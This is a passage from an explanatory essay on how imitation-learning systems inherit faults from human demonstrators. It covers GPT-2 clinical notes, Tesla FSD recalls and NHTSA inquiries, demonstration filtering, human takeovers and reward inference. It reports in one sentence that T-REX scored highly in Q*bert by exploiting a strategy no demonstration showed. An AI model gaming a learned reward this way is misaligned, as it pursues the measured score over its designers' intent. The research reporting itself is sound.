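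The model did not necessarily learn to write like a tired doctor. Tired doctors write predictable text, but a language model is built to predict text, so its writing will tend to be predictable even if every doctor it learned from was wide awake. Predictability also has more weight in the detector than any other feature of the writing. The researchers measured it with the same GPT-2 that wrote the histories, so the measurement in effect reflected how well the model could predict its own writing.

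The preprint's figures support this explanation. GPT-2's histories scored 189% above the average when it always chose the most likely next word, but only 8% above when it picked words at random in proportion to their probabilities. The doctors' histories scored 66% below the average, and the gap between −66% and 8% matches the published 74%. Both GPT-2 settings used the same network and training data, so tired doctors cannot explain the difference between them.

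A model that faithfully copies all the doctors, tired and rested, should also score about the same as they do. A much higher score means that something other than copying is raising it. To find out whether the tired doctors' notes contribute, researchers could train one model on everybody's notes and another on an equal number of notes by rested doctors, then compare the two using a separate measure of predictability. If both scored equally high, the tired doctors' notes would not be the cause.

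The racial and ethnic differences in the preprint are a better candidate for an inherited fault. Notes about Black and Hispanic patients had higher fatigue scores than notes about white patients. The difference was more than twice the gap between overnight and other shifts for Black patients, and nearly four times that gap for Hispanic patients. The doctors had not worked more days before seeing these patients. They may have paid these patients less attention, or the score may reflect something other than tiredness. In either case, a language model could learn to write more generic notes when the record indicates that a patient is Black or Hispanic. Hsu and colleagues do not report whether GPT-2's histories differed in this way.

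### What Tesla discloses about its training data

For driving, the most detailed public evidence is about Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD), which steers, brakes and changes lanes while a human driver supervises. Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety case for European regulators, describes the core of FSD as a neural network that learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". Some of the examples come from what Tesla calls Golden Manual driving, in which trained operators drive to collect labelled data. These operators have driven about 2 million miles in Europe, roughly twice as far as FSD has in Tesla's tests there. The training clips also include emergencies that most drivers never experience.

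Tesla confirms that FSD learns from people and that the company tries to choose good driving for the training data. These statements leave open how much of the data comes from ordinary customers, what share of the training is imitation, and what counts as high quality. The definition of high quality matters for inherited faults because a reviewer looking for smooth, safe driving might well accept a clip in which the driver rolls through an empty junction at walking pace.

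Tesla reports that in North America in 2025, cars using FSD had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile, depending on the type of road, than Teslas driven manually with active safety features. If that is right, FSD has not inherited everything that makes people crash. But a human supervises FSD and decides when to switch it on, and Tesla says it could not adjust for weather, traffic density or time of day. Collision rates are also a poor measure of minor offences, because a car can roll through thousands of stop signs without hitting anything.

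Tesla switched to a single network that turns camera input into driving commands in version 12 of its driving software, which reached customers in 2024. Earlier versions relied more on code that engineers wrote by hand, so a fault in them is less likely to have come from recordings of drivers.

### The rolling stop

In January 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars (NHTSA, 2022) because its Full Self-Driving software could take them through an all-way stop without stopping. Many drivers do the same, so this looks like a clear case of a machine copying a bad habit.

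Tesla had programmed the "rolling stop" function. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) dates it to a software release of 20 October 2020. According to Tesla's notice to owners, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, the car could use it only under certain conditions. There were seven conditions, according to Hill (2022), and the car could roll through a stop sign at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Tesla knew of no crashes related to the function. It met the regulator twice in January 2022, decided on the recall the day after the second meeting, and disabled the function with another update.

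Tesla's rolling-stop function came with seven conditions and a way to switch it off, which would be unlikely if a network had learned the habit from drivers. Hill notes that Tesla's reason for adding the function is unknown. The engineers may have wanted the car to drive as people do. If so, the human habit reached the car through their decision, and deleting recordings of drivers making rolling stops would not have removed it.

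The cause of a later recall is less clear. In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 cars because FSD could behave unsafely around intersections, for example by not stopping completely or by going straight from a turn-only lane, and did not always follow speed limits (Fortune (2023)). The rolling-stop function should already have been removed by then. A learned habit could explain the incomplete stops, but so could a missed sign or a mistake in hand-written code.

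Tesla's FSD still has trouble with stop signs. On test routes in six European cities, safety drivers intervened at 191 of 2,707 stop signs, or 7%, compared with under 1% at intersections. They did so to keep the car safe or to prevent a traffic offence, and Tesla counted none of the failures as safety-critical. The published totals do not separate rolling through stop signs from other mistakes, such as stopping in the wrong place. If Tesla counted incomplete stops by FSD and by its Golden Manual drivers at the same signs, it could see whether the rates match.

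### Red lights and wrong lanes

On 7 October 2025 the regulator NHTSA opened an inquiry into traffic offences by cars with FSD switched on, covering about 2.9 million vehicles. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes in which 23 people were injured and none killed. Most of the reports are complaints, in which drivers allege, for example, that FSD did not stay stopped at a red light, crossed a double yellow line or tried to turn the wrong way into a road.

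The crash reports are stronger evidence. In six of them, a Tesla using FSD entered an intersection against a red light and was then in a crash. NHTSA states that in a number of incidents FSD's commands "induced vehicle behavior that violated traffic safety laws". It therefore accepted that some violations happened, but had not determined their frequency, their cause or whether they amount to a safety defect. Two months later, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) reported 62 complaints and still referred to an "alleged defect". Electrek reported that the inquiry was still open in March 2026.

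It is unknown whether FSD learned these violations from drivers, and some of the details don't fit that explanation well. People who run a red light usually speed through just after it changes, but in at least some of the crashes, FSD appears to have stopped completely and then driven on while the light was still red. Several incidents also happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where NHTSA understands that Tesla has since addressed the problem. A habit learned from many drivers should appear at many intersections, so a cluster at one intersection suggests a local cause, such as confusing signals or a map error.

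The reports do not establish a rate, since sixty complaints could reflect a very rare fault or a common one that few people report. NHTSA has asked Tesla how many miles its cars drove with FSD on and how many incidents it knows of. Even with those figures, judging whether the system learned the fault from human drivers would require a count of how often the drivers in the training clips ran red lights.

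### When the learner misreads its data

A network can also fail at something its demonstrators did well, because it has linked their actions to the wrong thing in the recording. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine studied this problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). In their example, a car has a light on its dashboard that comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the camera can see it:

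1. In the recordings, the light is on in almost every frame where the driver is braking.
2. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the driver's actions very well.
3. On the road, a pedestrian steps out. Nobody has braked yet, so the light is off and the car keeps going.

If the dashboard had been hidden, the network would have had to detect the pedestrian. De Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in simulated control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the network's inputs, which made the clones perform worse. To fix this, they trained a network that could work with different subsets of its inputs, then used an expert's answers or a few trial runs to find a subset that worked.

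In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Felipe Codevilla and colleagues described a related fault that can leave a car stuck at a green light. Suppose a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light and the computer records five decisions a second. Of those 150 decisions, 149 are to stay still. A network that learns "if the speed is zero, stay still" is right for more than 99% of them, but once the car has stopped, it never moves again.

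The demonstrator in that study was a computer program with full information about the simulated traffic. It started moving when it should, so the network cannot have inherited the stalling from it. More recordings did not reliably help and could make the stalling more common, because they contained the same misleading link between standing still and staying still. Codevilla and colleagues reduced the stalling by also training the network to estimate the car's speed from the camera image, which made it rely more on the scene.

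These experiments are old, but the fault still occurs. The fast drone in the 2026 study *Aero-VPA* kept repeating its previous command and failed for much the same reason.

Causal confusion could explain a car that stops at a red light and then drives on. The network may have learned to move off when the cars beside it do, which usually works because neighbouring lanes often get a green light together. Such a car would stop correctly at its own red light, but enter the intersection when the next lane got a green arrow and the cars there moved. This is only a hypothesis about FSD, and the public reports are not detailed enough to confirm it.

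For every crash, NHTSA asked Tesla how FSD had classified the signal, whether that was correct and whether it conflicted with the map. The answers would help narrow down the cause. If FSD classified a red light as green, the problem lies in recognition. If it recognised the red light and went anyway, it could have copied drivers who run red lights or followed a misleading cue. Tesla could separate these explanations in a simulator by keeping the light red and changing only whether the neighbouring cars move. If the car goes only when they do, it is probably following them.

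### Speeding with the traffic and near schools

Tesla has asked European regulators to let FSD exceed the speed limit it detects if surrounding traffic is doing so. In support, it analysed 708 moments when FSD was over the detected limit. It excluded those in slow traffic, and in 98% of the remaining 680, FSD was driving no faster than the median nearby vehicle. The study doesn't measure how often FSD exceeds the detected limit, because it only included moments when FSD was doing so.

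Engineers clearly decided to allow this speeding, though the network may have learned from drivers how fast to go within that allowance. The close match with other traffic does not show that it did, because a car can measure the speed of nearby cars and match it without having learned the habit from recordings. Tesla also argues that the detected limit is sometimes wrong and that following the traffic corrects for this. Whether the speeding is a fault depends on whether the car is judged against the legal limit or the flow of traffic.

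The newest case concerns Tesla's driverless taxis. On 23 September 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that they exceed the speed limit in active school zones, with links to three videos. The agency opened a review of about 1,000 vehicles on 9 October, according to its *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). The petition does not report any crashes. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) adds that the agency had not yet decided whether to begin a full investigation and that Tesla had not immediately responded to a request for comment. If the taxis do speed, the cause is unknown.

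The taxis might have learned to speed past schools from drivers who do. They might have a programmed allowance for keeping up with traffic, like the one Tesla wants in Europe. Or they might misread the limit, which in many school zones applies only at certain hours or while a light is flashing. Some evidence supports misreading. In September, Claims Journal reported that a Belgian safety group found that Tesla's supervised system often misreads speed limits. However, FSD passed 649 of 652 school-zone tests on Tesla's European routes, though with a safety driver on board and on different roads.

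The taxis' logs could establish how often the taxis speed, which three videos cannot. If the logs show that a car recognised the school limit and exceeded it on an empty road, that would rule out misreading and keeping up with traffic, and make a habit learned from drivers more likely. If the car speeds only where the sign is hard to read, it is more likely failing to recognise the limit.

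## Removing bad demonstrations and adding human corrections

If Tesla found from its logs that its taxis had learned to speed past schools from human drivers, it could delete those drivers' recordings and retrain the network. It could also put a person in the car to take over whenever it speeds, and then train on the corrections. Both remedies require someone who can recognise the fault.

### How much operator skill matters

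Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, had six people control simulated robot arms remotely. Two were experienced, two were adequate and two were inexperienced. Each recorded 50 demonstrations per task. One task was to move a drinks can from one bin to another, and a harder one was to pick up a square nut and fit it over a rod. The researchers then trained an ordinary clone, which reacts only to what it currently observes, and a clone with a memory of earlier observations. These are their success rates:

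| Operators in the training data | Can, ordinary clone | Can, clone with memory | Nut, ordinary clone | Nut, clone with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (100 demonstrations) | 56.7% | 92.0% | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Adequate (100) | 72.0% | 95.3% | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| Experienced (100) | 83.3% | 99.3% | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Experienced and inexperienced (200) | 76.0% | 100% | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| All six (300) | 86.0% | 100% | 52.7% | 78.0% |

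Operator skill mattered a great deal on the nut task, but it made very little difference to the clone with memory on the can task. Adding inexperienced operators' recordings to those of experienced operators made the ordinary clone worse at the nut task but made the clone with memory better. Whether a recording is worth deleting can therefore depend on which network is being trained.

Having more demonstrations did not fully make up for their lower quality. The clone with memory fitted the nut 84% of the time after training on 200 demonstrations from a single experienced operator, and 78% of the time after training on 300 from the mixed group. Some of that difference may come from one person doing the task consistently, not just from skill.

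### Scoring each episode

The most direct way to select data is to score every recording and drop those with low scores. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Siemens that does this for people who control a humanoid robot remotely. It combines four measurements into a score from 0 to 10: how often the robot's commands come close to their limits, how jerky its motion is, how often the gripper opens and closes, and how long the robot stands still. A vision-language model also estimates the task's progress from the video to detect steps the operator had to repeat.

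The researchers checked the system on 100 recordings, of which an expert had judged 28 to be failures. The system flagged 26, and 24 of those were real failures. It missed four failures because something blocked the camera's view or progress was hard to see.

The system also gives operators written feedback on what to change before their next attempt. In one recording, the robot successfully passed an object from one hand to the other, but with both arms stretched almost to their limits. This would not have been obvious from the video alone. The feedback identified the moments when it happened and suggested a correction.

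Three novices tried the system. On the handover task, the one who received feedback succeeded in 87% of 30 attempts, and the two who did not succeeded in 67% and 53%. Only one person received feedback, so natural ability could explain the result. The study counted an attempt as successful if it contained no more than three errors, and the system identified the errors the study reports, so the operator who got feedback may simply have learned to avoid the errors the system detects. Narayanan and colleagues did not test whether a robot trained on the better-scoring demonstrations performs better.

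Any such score depends on what its designers chose to measure. A pilot who keeps a drone still for two minutes to make sure a figure is not a child would lose points for not moving. Narayanan and colleagues set their thresholds from expert demonstrations, so a habit that all the experts share would count as normal.

Some demonstrations are bad because the equipment makes certain movements difficult, such as holding a tool at an exact angle while moving it or turning a robot's wrist through several full rotations. In *Hybrid Imitation Learning*, van Haastregt, Orthmann and colleagues (2025) let operators trigger built-in routines for such movements. When the researchers inserted one of these routines into existing human demonstrations of the nut task, the success rate of a network that used only a wrist-mounted camera rose from 37% to 53%. Filtering could not have supplied that movement if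 none of the operators could perform it well.

### Estimating each operator's skill

A company with thousands of drivers may not know which of them are good. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, work this out from the recordings themselves, using only a label for who made each one. Their method, ILEED, gives each operator a skill level ρ between 0 and 1 and assumes that

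operator's probability of an action = ρ × best policy's probability + (1 − ρ) / number of possible actions

An operator with skill level ρ = 1 follows the best policy exactly, and one with ρ = 0 picks actions at random. If there are five possible actions and the best policy always brakes, an operator with ρ = 0.9 brakes 92% of the time and one with ρ = 0.2 brakes 36% of the time. The method estimates both the best policy and the skill levels by searching for the combination that makes the recorded actions most probable. Once it rates an operator as unskilled, that person's odd choices have little influence on the learned policy.

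On Mandlekar and colleagues' nut task, ILEED's success rate averaged 66.4% across seven mixtures of operators, compared with 61.6% for the clone with memory. It gained between 3 and 8 points on six of the mixtures and nothing on the full set of 300 demonstrations. Given chess endgames from five groups of players, without their ratings, ILEED also ranked the groups correctly by skill, though its estimates for the top two were almost equal.

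ILEED can also account for skill that varies with the situation. In a simulated test, each of three demonstrators had mastered a different room and acted almost entirely at random in the other two. The learned policy scored 0.70 out of 1, and the best demonstrator scored 0.44. This version did not improve the results with human demonstrations.

The formula cannot represent a mistake that operators share, because it treats all lack of skill as randomness. Suppose that at a certain junction four drivers always brake late and a fifth always brakes on time. If the computer assumes late braking is best, it can treat the four as perfectly skilled and the fifth as tossing a coin, which gives each set of five recorded decisions a probability of 1/2. If it assumes braking on time is best, it has to treat four drivers as tossing coins, and the probability falls to 1/16. It therefore chooses late braking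 and rates the only good driver as the worst. Beliaev and colleagues acknowledge that their model of poor performance is simple and plan to try others.

An outside measure of success would avoid this mistake. In *OIL* (2018), Li, Müller and colleagues train a simulated car and a racing drone from several imperfect teachers. At each stage, a simulator runs every teacher from the same starting point and scores the result, and the learner copies the best teacher if that teacher outscored it. The learner ended up better than all its teachers. But the teachers were simple computer programs, which a simulator can restart as often as necessary. Researchers can't return several tired drivers to the same moment of an emergency, and the score would still have to penalize the fault.

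### Judging demonstrations by what the robot does with them

Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, start from the robot's own failures. Two operators may both pick up a spoon successfully, one by the handle and the other by the edge of the bowl. If the robot tends to drop the spoon when it copies the second grip, those demonstrations are poor training data even though the operator never dropped anything. The method, Demo-SCORE, has four steps:

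1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Let the robot attempt the task with versions of the policy saved at several points during training, and record whether each attempt succeeds.
3. Train small networks to predict, from the robot's position at a single moment, whether the attempt will succeed. Each one learns from the attempts of a different saved version. Keep the network that predicts best on the attempts of the last version, which none of them has seen.
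4. Apply that network to every moment of every demonstration and average its predictions. Discard the demonstrations that fall below a threshold, and train the policy again on the rest.

The threshold is the network's average prediction over the attempts it learned from. If that average is 0.6, a demonstration averaging 0.7 stays in the data and one averaging 0.4 is removed.

In a simulated version of the nut task, the researchers mixed human demonstrations with those of two computer programs that gripped the nut differently. Across six mixtures, Demo-SCORE raised average success from 79.9% to 94.4%. Keeping all the demonstrations and adding the robot's own successful attempts gave 88.2%. The filter removed between 16% and 67% of the demonstrations, depending on the mixture. Average success was still 92% when the researchers used only ten training attempts from each saved version and fewer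 than 100 attempts in all. Success fell further, to 88.5%, when they did not test the predictors on a different version's attempts.

Filtering raised success by 15 to 40 percentage points on four tasks with real robot arms, measured over 30 attempts each. When the task was picking up a strawberry, the filter mostly removed demonstrations that approached it from above. For a marker pen, it mostly removed those that gripped the edge of the cap. Chen and colleagues note that a person reviewing the recordings might not have recognised either as a problem. On a longer task, filling a cup with jellybeans, the robot never succeeded before filtering and succeeded 20% of the time afterwards.

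All the demonstrations in these tests had succeeded, so the filter mainly reduced the copying gap by removing techniques that worked for people but not for the robot. The filter needs a first policy that sometimes completes the task, or at least parts of it, because otherwise it cannot separate good attempts from bad ones.

### Misconduct that succeeds

A filter that keeps only successful demonstrations will also keep successful ones that involve misconduct. Suppose the driver speeds in 100 of 1,000 recorded deliveries, and 95% of the speeding drivers and 85% of the others arrive on time. Keeping only the punctual deliveries leaves 95 with speeding and 765 without, so the share with speeding rises from 10% to 11%. Demo-SCORE could increase that share further. If the robot's own attempts succeed more often at high speed, Demo-SCORE's predictor will learn to associate speed with success and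 discard demonstrations from careful drivers.

The same four steps could work against misconduct if whoever labels the robot's attempts counts every breach of a rule as a failure. Speeding is easy to label because a computer can compare the car's speed with the limit. The computer could also check the original recordings this way, without training a predictor. Unlawful attacks are much harder to label because the record may not show who was hit.

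Deleting a bad demonstration also removes the situation it recorded. Suppose 200 of 10,000 recordings show a child running into the road, and in 120 of them the driver swerves into oncoming traffic. Deleting those 120 is better than letting the network copy the swerve, but it leaves only 80 examples of the emergency to learn from. If every driver swerved, no examples would be left, and the network's behaviour in that emergency would depend on what it had learned from other situations.

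### What recorded mistakes teach

Mistakes can be worth keeping if the recording also shows how the operator recovered. In *From Virtual Demonstration to Real-World Manipulation Using LSTM and MDN*, Rahmatizadeh, Abolghasemi and colleagues (2018) recorded one person moving a virtual gripper with a mouse and keyboard. The person sometimes missed the object, dropped it or pushed it too far, and usually tried again. The researchers kept all of this in the training data, including attempts that ended in failure.

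They then transferred the network to a real robot arm, where the gripper size and friction were different. The arm put a box on a shelf in 80% of 20 attempts and pushed one into a marked area in 60%. It often made mistakes and recovered. For example, when it missed a corner it was pushing to turn the box, it tried again closer to the middle. Rahmatizadeh and colleagues argue that it would rarely have finished a task without this ability. But they did not train a second network on demonstrations without mistakes, so the study does not measure how much the recorded mistakes helped.

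Failures are less useful if nobody recovers from them. Mandlekar and colleagues also built a dataset with one successful and one failed human attempt from each starting position of the can task. Their clone with memory succeeded 70% of the time after training on this dataset, well below the 92% it achieved with the inexperienced operators' demonstrations. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ in other ways, but one would expect behaviour cloning to copy the failures as readily as the successes.

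Strict filtering can therefore make a policy brittle. Chen and colleagues warn that Demo-SCORE may reduce the range of situations the robot can handle, and recommend it only for the final stage of training, after the robot has learned from a broader set of demonstrations. A compromise is to cut out the mistake and keep the recovery. When Chen and colleagues filtered short segments instead of whole demonstrations, average success on the nut task was 93.4%, almost the same as before. Their demonstrations contained no deliberate errors, so this result shows only that splitting recordings does little harm. Training on human takeovers is a stronger test of the idea, because the robot makes the mistake and the person supplies the recovery.

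### Letting the human decide when to take over

In DAgger, an expert shows what to do in situations the learner has reached, which is awkward when the expert is a person. In one version, the driver's steering has no effect on the car, so the driver cannot feel whether a correction was right. In another, the computer randomly switches control between the driver and the network from moment to moment, which can feel like a delay in the steering and lead the driver to overcorrect.

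Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger* (HG stands for "human-gated"), let the human decide when to take over. The network first learns from ordinary driving. It then drives while a person watches. When she thinks the car has entered a dangerous situation, she takes over, steers it back to safety and returns control. The computer adds only her actions during the takeover to the training data. After each round, the network trains again on everything collected so far. The orchard drone described earlier learned from its pilot's takeovers in much the same way.

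Kelly and colleagues tested this on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked vehicles. The network trained by HG-DAgger hit nothing and never left the road. The DAgger network and the plain clone each had one collision, but the DAgger network left the road once and the clone six times. Those two networks each drove only about a kilometre, and Kelly and colleagues treat the result as a reason for further testing, not as proof.

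Takeovers can also help identify dangerous situations. Kelly and colleagues trained a group of networks together and measured how much they disagreed when the human stepped in. They used the average disagreement from the most recent quarter of takeovers as a danger threshold. In simulation, the car collided about 12 times as often per metre when it started in a situation above the threshold as when it started below it.

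### Falling takeover rates

The largest recent test is *I3L* (October 2026), in which Ai, Luey and colleagues applied HG-DAgger to eight tasks on three kinds of robot. The tasks included preparing breakfast bowls and packing books into storage, which take a wheeled, two-armed robot about two minutes. The operator holds a pair of motorised arms that follow the robot's movements, and takes control by touching the grips.

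The researchers compared adding 100 demonstrations with adding 100 runs that contained corrections, collected over four rounds of 25. The extra demonstrations raised average success from 25.6% to 58.3%. The corrections raised it to 93.9%, with at least 90% on every task. In a simulated task that involved opening a fridge, extra demonstrations lowered success from 39.6% to 30.4%, while corrections raised it to 90%. Retraining between rounds contributed to that gain. When all 100 correction runs were collected from the original policy, success on the fridge task was 80%, because the later corrections could not address mistakes that only an improved policy would make.

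Ai and colleagues also tested whether the robot should learn from its own part of each run. On a simulated strawberry-picking task, training on everything gave a success rate of 10.8%, while training on only the original demonstrations and the corrections gave 92.8%. On the fridge task, the two approaches performed similarly, at 88% and 90%. Recorded mistakes can therefore severely reduce performance when the network learns to imitate them, even if the recovery follows immediately. In both simulated tasks, a person decided when to intervene but a computer program carried out the correction, so these results do not include human errors in the corrections.

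Three people with different amounts of experience then each trained a real robot arm to hang up a mug, over three rounds of 25 attempts. The share of time under human control fell for all three:

| Operator | After the first round | After all three rounds combined |
|---|---|---|
| A | 16.1% | 11.8% |
| B | 34.6% | 19.9% |
| C | 16.4% | 14.7% |

The right-hand figures include the first round, so the later rounds needed even less help than these figures show. If the rounds were equally long, operator B was in control about 13% of the time in the second and third rounds.

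These percentages count only the time when a human was steering. The operators also had to watch the rest of every run, and Ai and colleagues did not measure that time. The fall from 34.6% to 19.9% is therefore not an equal saving in labour.

A falling takeover rate is also weak evidence that the robot has stopped making mistakes, because the rate includes only the mistakes the supervisor chose to correct. Imagine a car that makes 100 errors a day. In 60 of them it drifts out of its lane, which the supervisor corrects. In the other 40 it follows the car in front too closely, which she doesn't correct because she drives that way herself. After several rounds of training, the car drifts only five times a day but still follows too closely 40 times. Takeovers have fallen by 92%, but total errors by only 55%.

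### Whether the corrector has the same fault

Corrections work best on faults that the supervisor does not share, such as drifting and other copying errors by the learner, or random slips by earlier operators. When the learner shows a bias that most operators share, the supervisor usually won't take over. Kelly and colleagues' danger threshold has the same weakness, because it comes from the moments when the supervisor became worried.

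Kelly and colleagues add that their method does not suit tasks in which a person cannot quickly recognise danger and react. These include some of the decisions where inherited faults would do the most harm. If an automatic system had chosen the target in Kabul, the Americans who mistook Zemari Ahmadi for a bomber would probably have let the strike go ahead without logging a correction.

People can also give corrections that do not match their own behaviour. In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) asked ten students to teach a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. Each student trained one policy by giving 60 demonstrations with a game controller. For a second policy, the student gave 20 demonstrations, then watched 40 of the robot's attempts on video at half speed and used a mouse to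 mark what it should have done. The robot succeeded about 60% of the time when trained on demonstrations alone and 40% when trained with the video corrections.

Five of the students later tried to reproduce their own controller movements in the video interface. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, their corrections scored 0.60 for rotating the arm and only 0.22 for extending it. The robot's early attempts also took it into awkward positions that needed more complicated manoeuvres, so misjudged corrections were probably not the only problem. Still, the result is a reason to prefer takeovers, in which the supervisor feels or sees the effect of each correction, over instructions given afterwards from a screen. A remote drone supervisor who takes over also sees the effect, but only through the camera.

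Tired supervisors will make some scattered mistakes, but more data can compensate for those. In one of Laskey and colleagues' simulations, the computer replaced the expert's answer with a random one 30% of the time, and the learner needed more examples but eventually performed as well as it did with perfect answers. But tired supervisors also tend to take over late, so the recorded recovery starts from a more dangerous position. The network then learns how to escape from that position but gets no example of how to avoid it.

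Supervising a good policy may make this worse, because there is less to do. A supervisor who has not touched the controls for two hours may respond more slowly when the car needs help than one who has stayed involved by intervening every minute. The study of tired doctors is a reason to take the risk seriously, though the effect on robot supervisors could be much larger or smaller. A developer could measure the effect by replaying the same scenes at the start and end of a shift and comparing the takeovers.

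### A second reviewer

Having another person check the corrections helps if the two people miss different things. Suppose each reviewer misses 20 of every 100 faults. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only about four of the same faults. But if ten of the 20 are faults that nobody with the same training would notice, both will miss about 11, and a third or fourth reviewer would hardly reduce that number.

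It therefore makes sense to choose a reviewer with different information or a different standard. Narayanan and colleagues found that the human expert was better at judging subtle progress on video, while the software was more thorough at linking faults in the robot's movements to what was happening in the task. For traffic offences, the standard can be the law. A company can tell its safety drivers to take over whenever the car breaks a rule, even one they would break in their own cars. Tesla's safety drivers in Europe already intervened at stop signs partly to prevent offences, and those takeovers could serve as training data.

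A second reviewer also needs the power to change the label. Before the Uruzgan airstrike, the drone crew disputed the image analysts' report of children. If engineers had built a training set from that mission, the analysts' correct judgement would have helped only if the engineers had used it, rather than the crew's, as the label.

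## Inferring what a flawed operator meant to do

Filters and corrections work only if somebody notices the fault. *Inverse reinforcement learning* instead searches for the reward that the operator seems to have been pursuing. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains a controller to pursue that reward better than the operator did. If a tired driver wobbles while trying to stay in her lane, the car should learn to stay in the lane without wobbling.

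A reward can also be more useful than a copied policy when conditions change. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) explain in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that engineers infer rewards because they often don't know where the machine will work. A car that has learned why drivers slow down could apply that reason on a kind of road none of them drove.

### The noisy-human model

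To get from actions back to goals, the program needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is that people take better actions more often, but not always. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, write it as

probability of an action ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

An action's value is the total reward the person can expect after taking it, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best action. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person comes closer to never making a mistake.

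Suppose a driver sees an amber light, and stopping is worth one point more to her than driving on. With β at 1, she stops with probability e / (e + 1), or 73%. With β at 3, she stops 95% of the time. Inverse reinforcement learning runs this calculation backwards. If she stopped at 73 of 100 amber lights and β is 1, stopping must be worth about one point more to her. A controller that maximises this reward stops every time, so it doesn't repeat her 27 mistakes.

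The same calculation goes wrong when most operators make the same mistake. In the earlier example of the child in the road, where 60% of drivers swerve into the oncoming lane and 40% brake, the model scores swerving 0.4 points higher, so the controller always swerves. The method can avoid this if the reward has only a few general terms, such as collisions and journey time. Drivers steer clear of oncoming cars in thousands of ordinary recordings, so the model may learn a heavy penalty for hitting one and treat the rare swerves as noise. This does not correct a habit that runs through the whole record, such as following too closely. The model also treats each slip as independent, which is wrong when errors persist over time.

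### Learning a reward from rankings

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, argue that most inverse reinforcement learning stays tied to the demonstrator's level because it looks for a reward that makes the demonstrations seem nearly perfect. Their method, T-REX, looks for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. It needs a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best, and then takes two steps:

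1. A network gives every moment of a run a reward, and the program adds these up over the run. Training adjusts the network so that higher-ranked runs get higher totals.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a controller to maximise the network's reward.

The first step uses the formula

probability that run B is better than run A = exp(total for B) / [exp(total for A) + exp(total for B)]

If the network gives A a total of 3 and B a total of 5, it assigns an 88% probability to B being better. The log loss is 0.13 if B is ranked higher and 2.13 if A is.

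The method can go beyond the best demonstration by continuing a trend. Suppose a driver kept gaps of 10, 15 and 20 metres on three drives, and a reviewer ranked the drives with longer gaps as safer. The network may learn that longer gaps are better, and the controller may then keep a gap of 40 metres, longer than in any of the drives. But the three drives don't show where a longer gap stops helping, so the controller might also never join traffic. If the reviewer ranked the drives by punctuality instead, the controller could drive faster than the driver ever did.

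Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, using 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained programs. It beat the best demonstration in seven games and scored more than twice as high in four. In *Q\*bert* it scored over 32,000 points, against 800 for the best demonstration, by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge, which no demonstration showed. In *Hero* it scored nothing, although the best demonstration had scored 13,235. When it learned from recordings of novice human players, ranked by their true scores, it beat the best player in three of five games.

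The ranking does not have to be perfect. In a test with a simulated hopping robot, T-REX tolerated errors in about 15% of the pairs. When online workers ranked the Atari demonstrations by watching videos, they agreed with the true scores on 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight. It also learned useful rewards from demonstrations ranked only by when they were recorded. That ranking assumes the demonstrator improves with practice, but a driver on a long shift could get worse with fatigue.

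A later comparison was less favourable to T-REX. In *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) collected landings of a simulated lunar lander by non-expert players using a game controller. The players averaged 173 points, while T-REX scored −569. T-REX beat the demonstrators' average on three of five other tasks, where the demonstrations came from programs. The tests used little tuning, so T-REX might do better with more. A version given hand-picked measures of cost did best of all the methods on the hopping robot.

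The 2025 study's own method uses such a list of costs, which for the lander includes its speed, tilt and distance from the landing pad. Training penalises the controller unless it beats a demonstration on every cost by a margin. If the controller succeeds, the demonstrator should accept the result however she weighs the costs. One version scored 193 on the human landings, slightly above the players, but the other four scored between −487 and 6. T-REX, which lacks this check, kept a pole balanced on a cart almost perfectly but slid the cart about much more than the demonstrators had.

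Like training on measured outcomes, this method corrects a fault that the demonstrators share only if the fault is on the list. Asking the demonstrators what they approve of would not reliably reveal such a fault, because drivers who tailgate presumably find tailgating acceptable.

### Looking for the intended action nearby

In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey (2025) infer the operator's intended action directly, without inferring a reward. Their method, Counter-BC, assumes that the intended action was close to the recorded one. The network can choose any action within a distance Δ of each recorded action, and the loss is lowest when it confidently picks one. Networks tend to give similar outputs in similar situations, so the freedom to deviate from the recorded actions leads to a simpler and steadier policy.

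Suppose a driver gives steering commands of 0.30, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.05 in four nearly identical situations. With Δ at 0.15, every value from 0.15 to 0.20 lies within all four circles, so the network can steer steadily and stay consistent with all four commands. With Δ at 0.05, no single value lies within all four circles. When Δ is zero, the method becomes ordinary behaviour cloning, and when Δ is very large, the driver's actions might not constrain the network at all.

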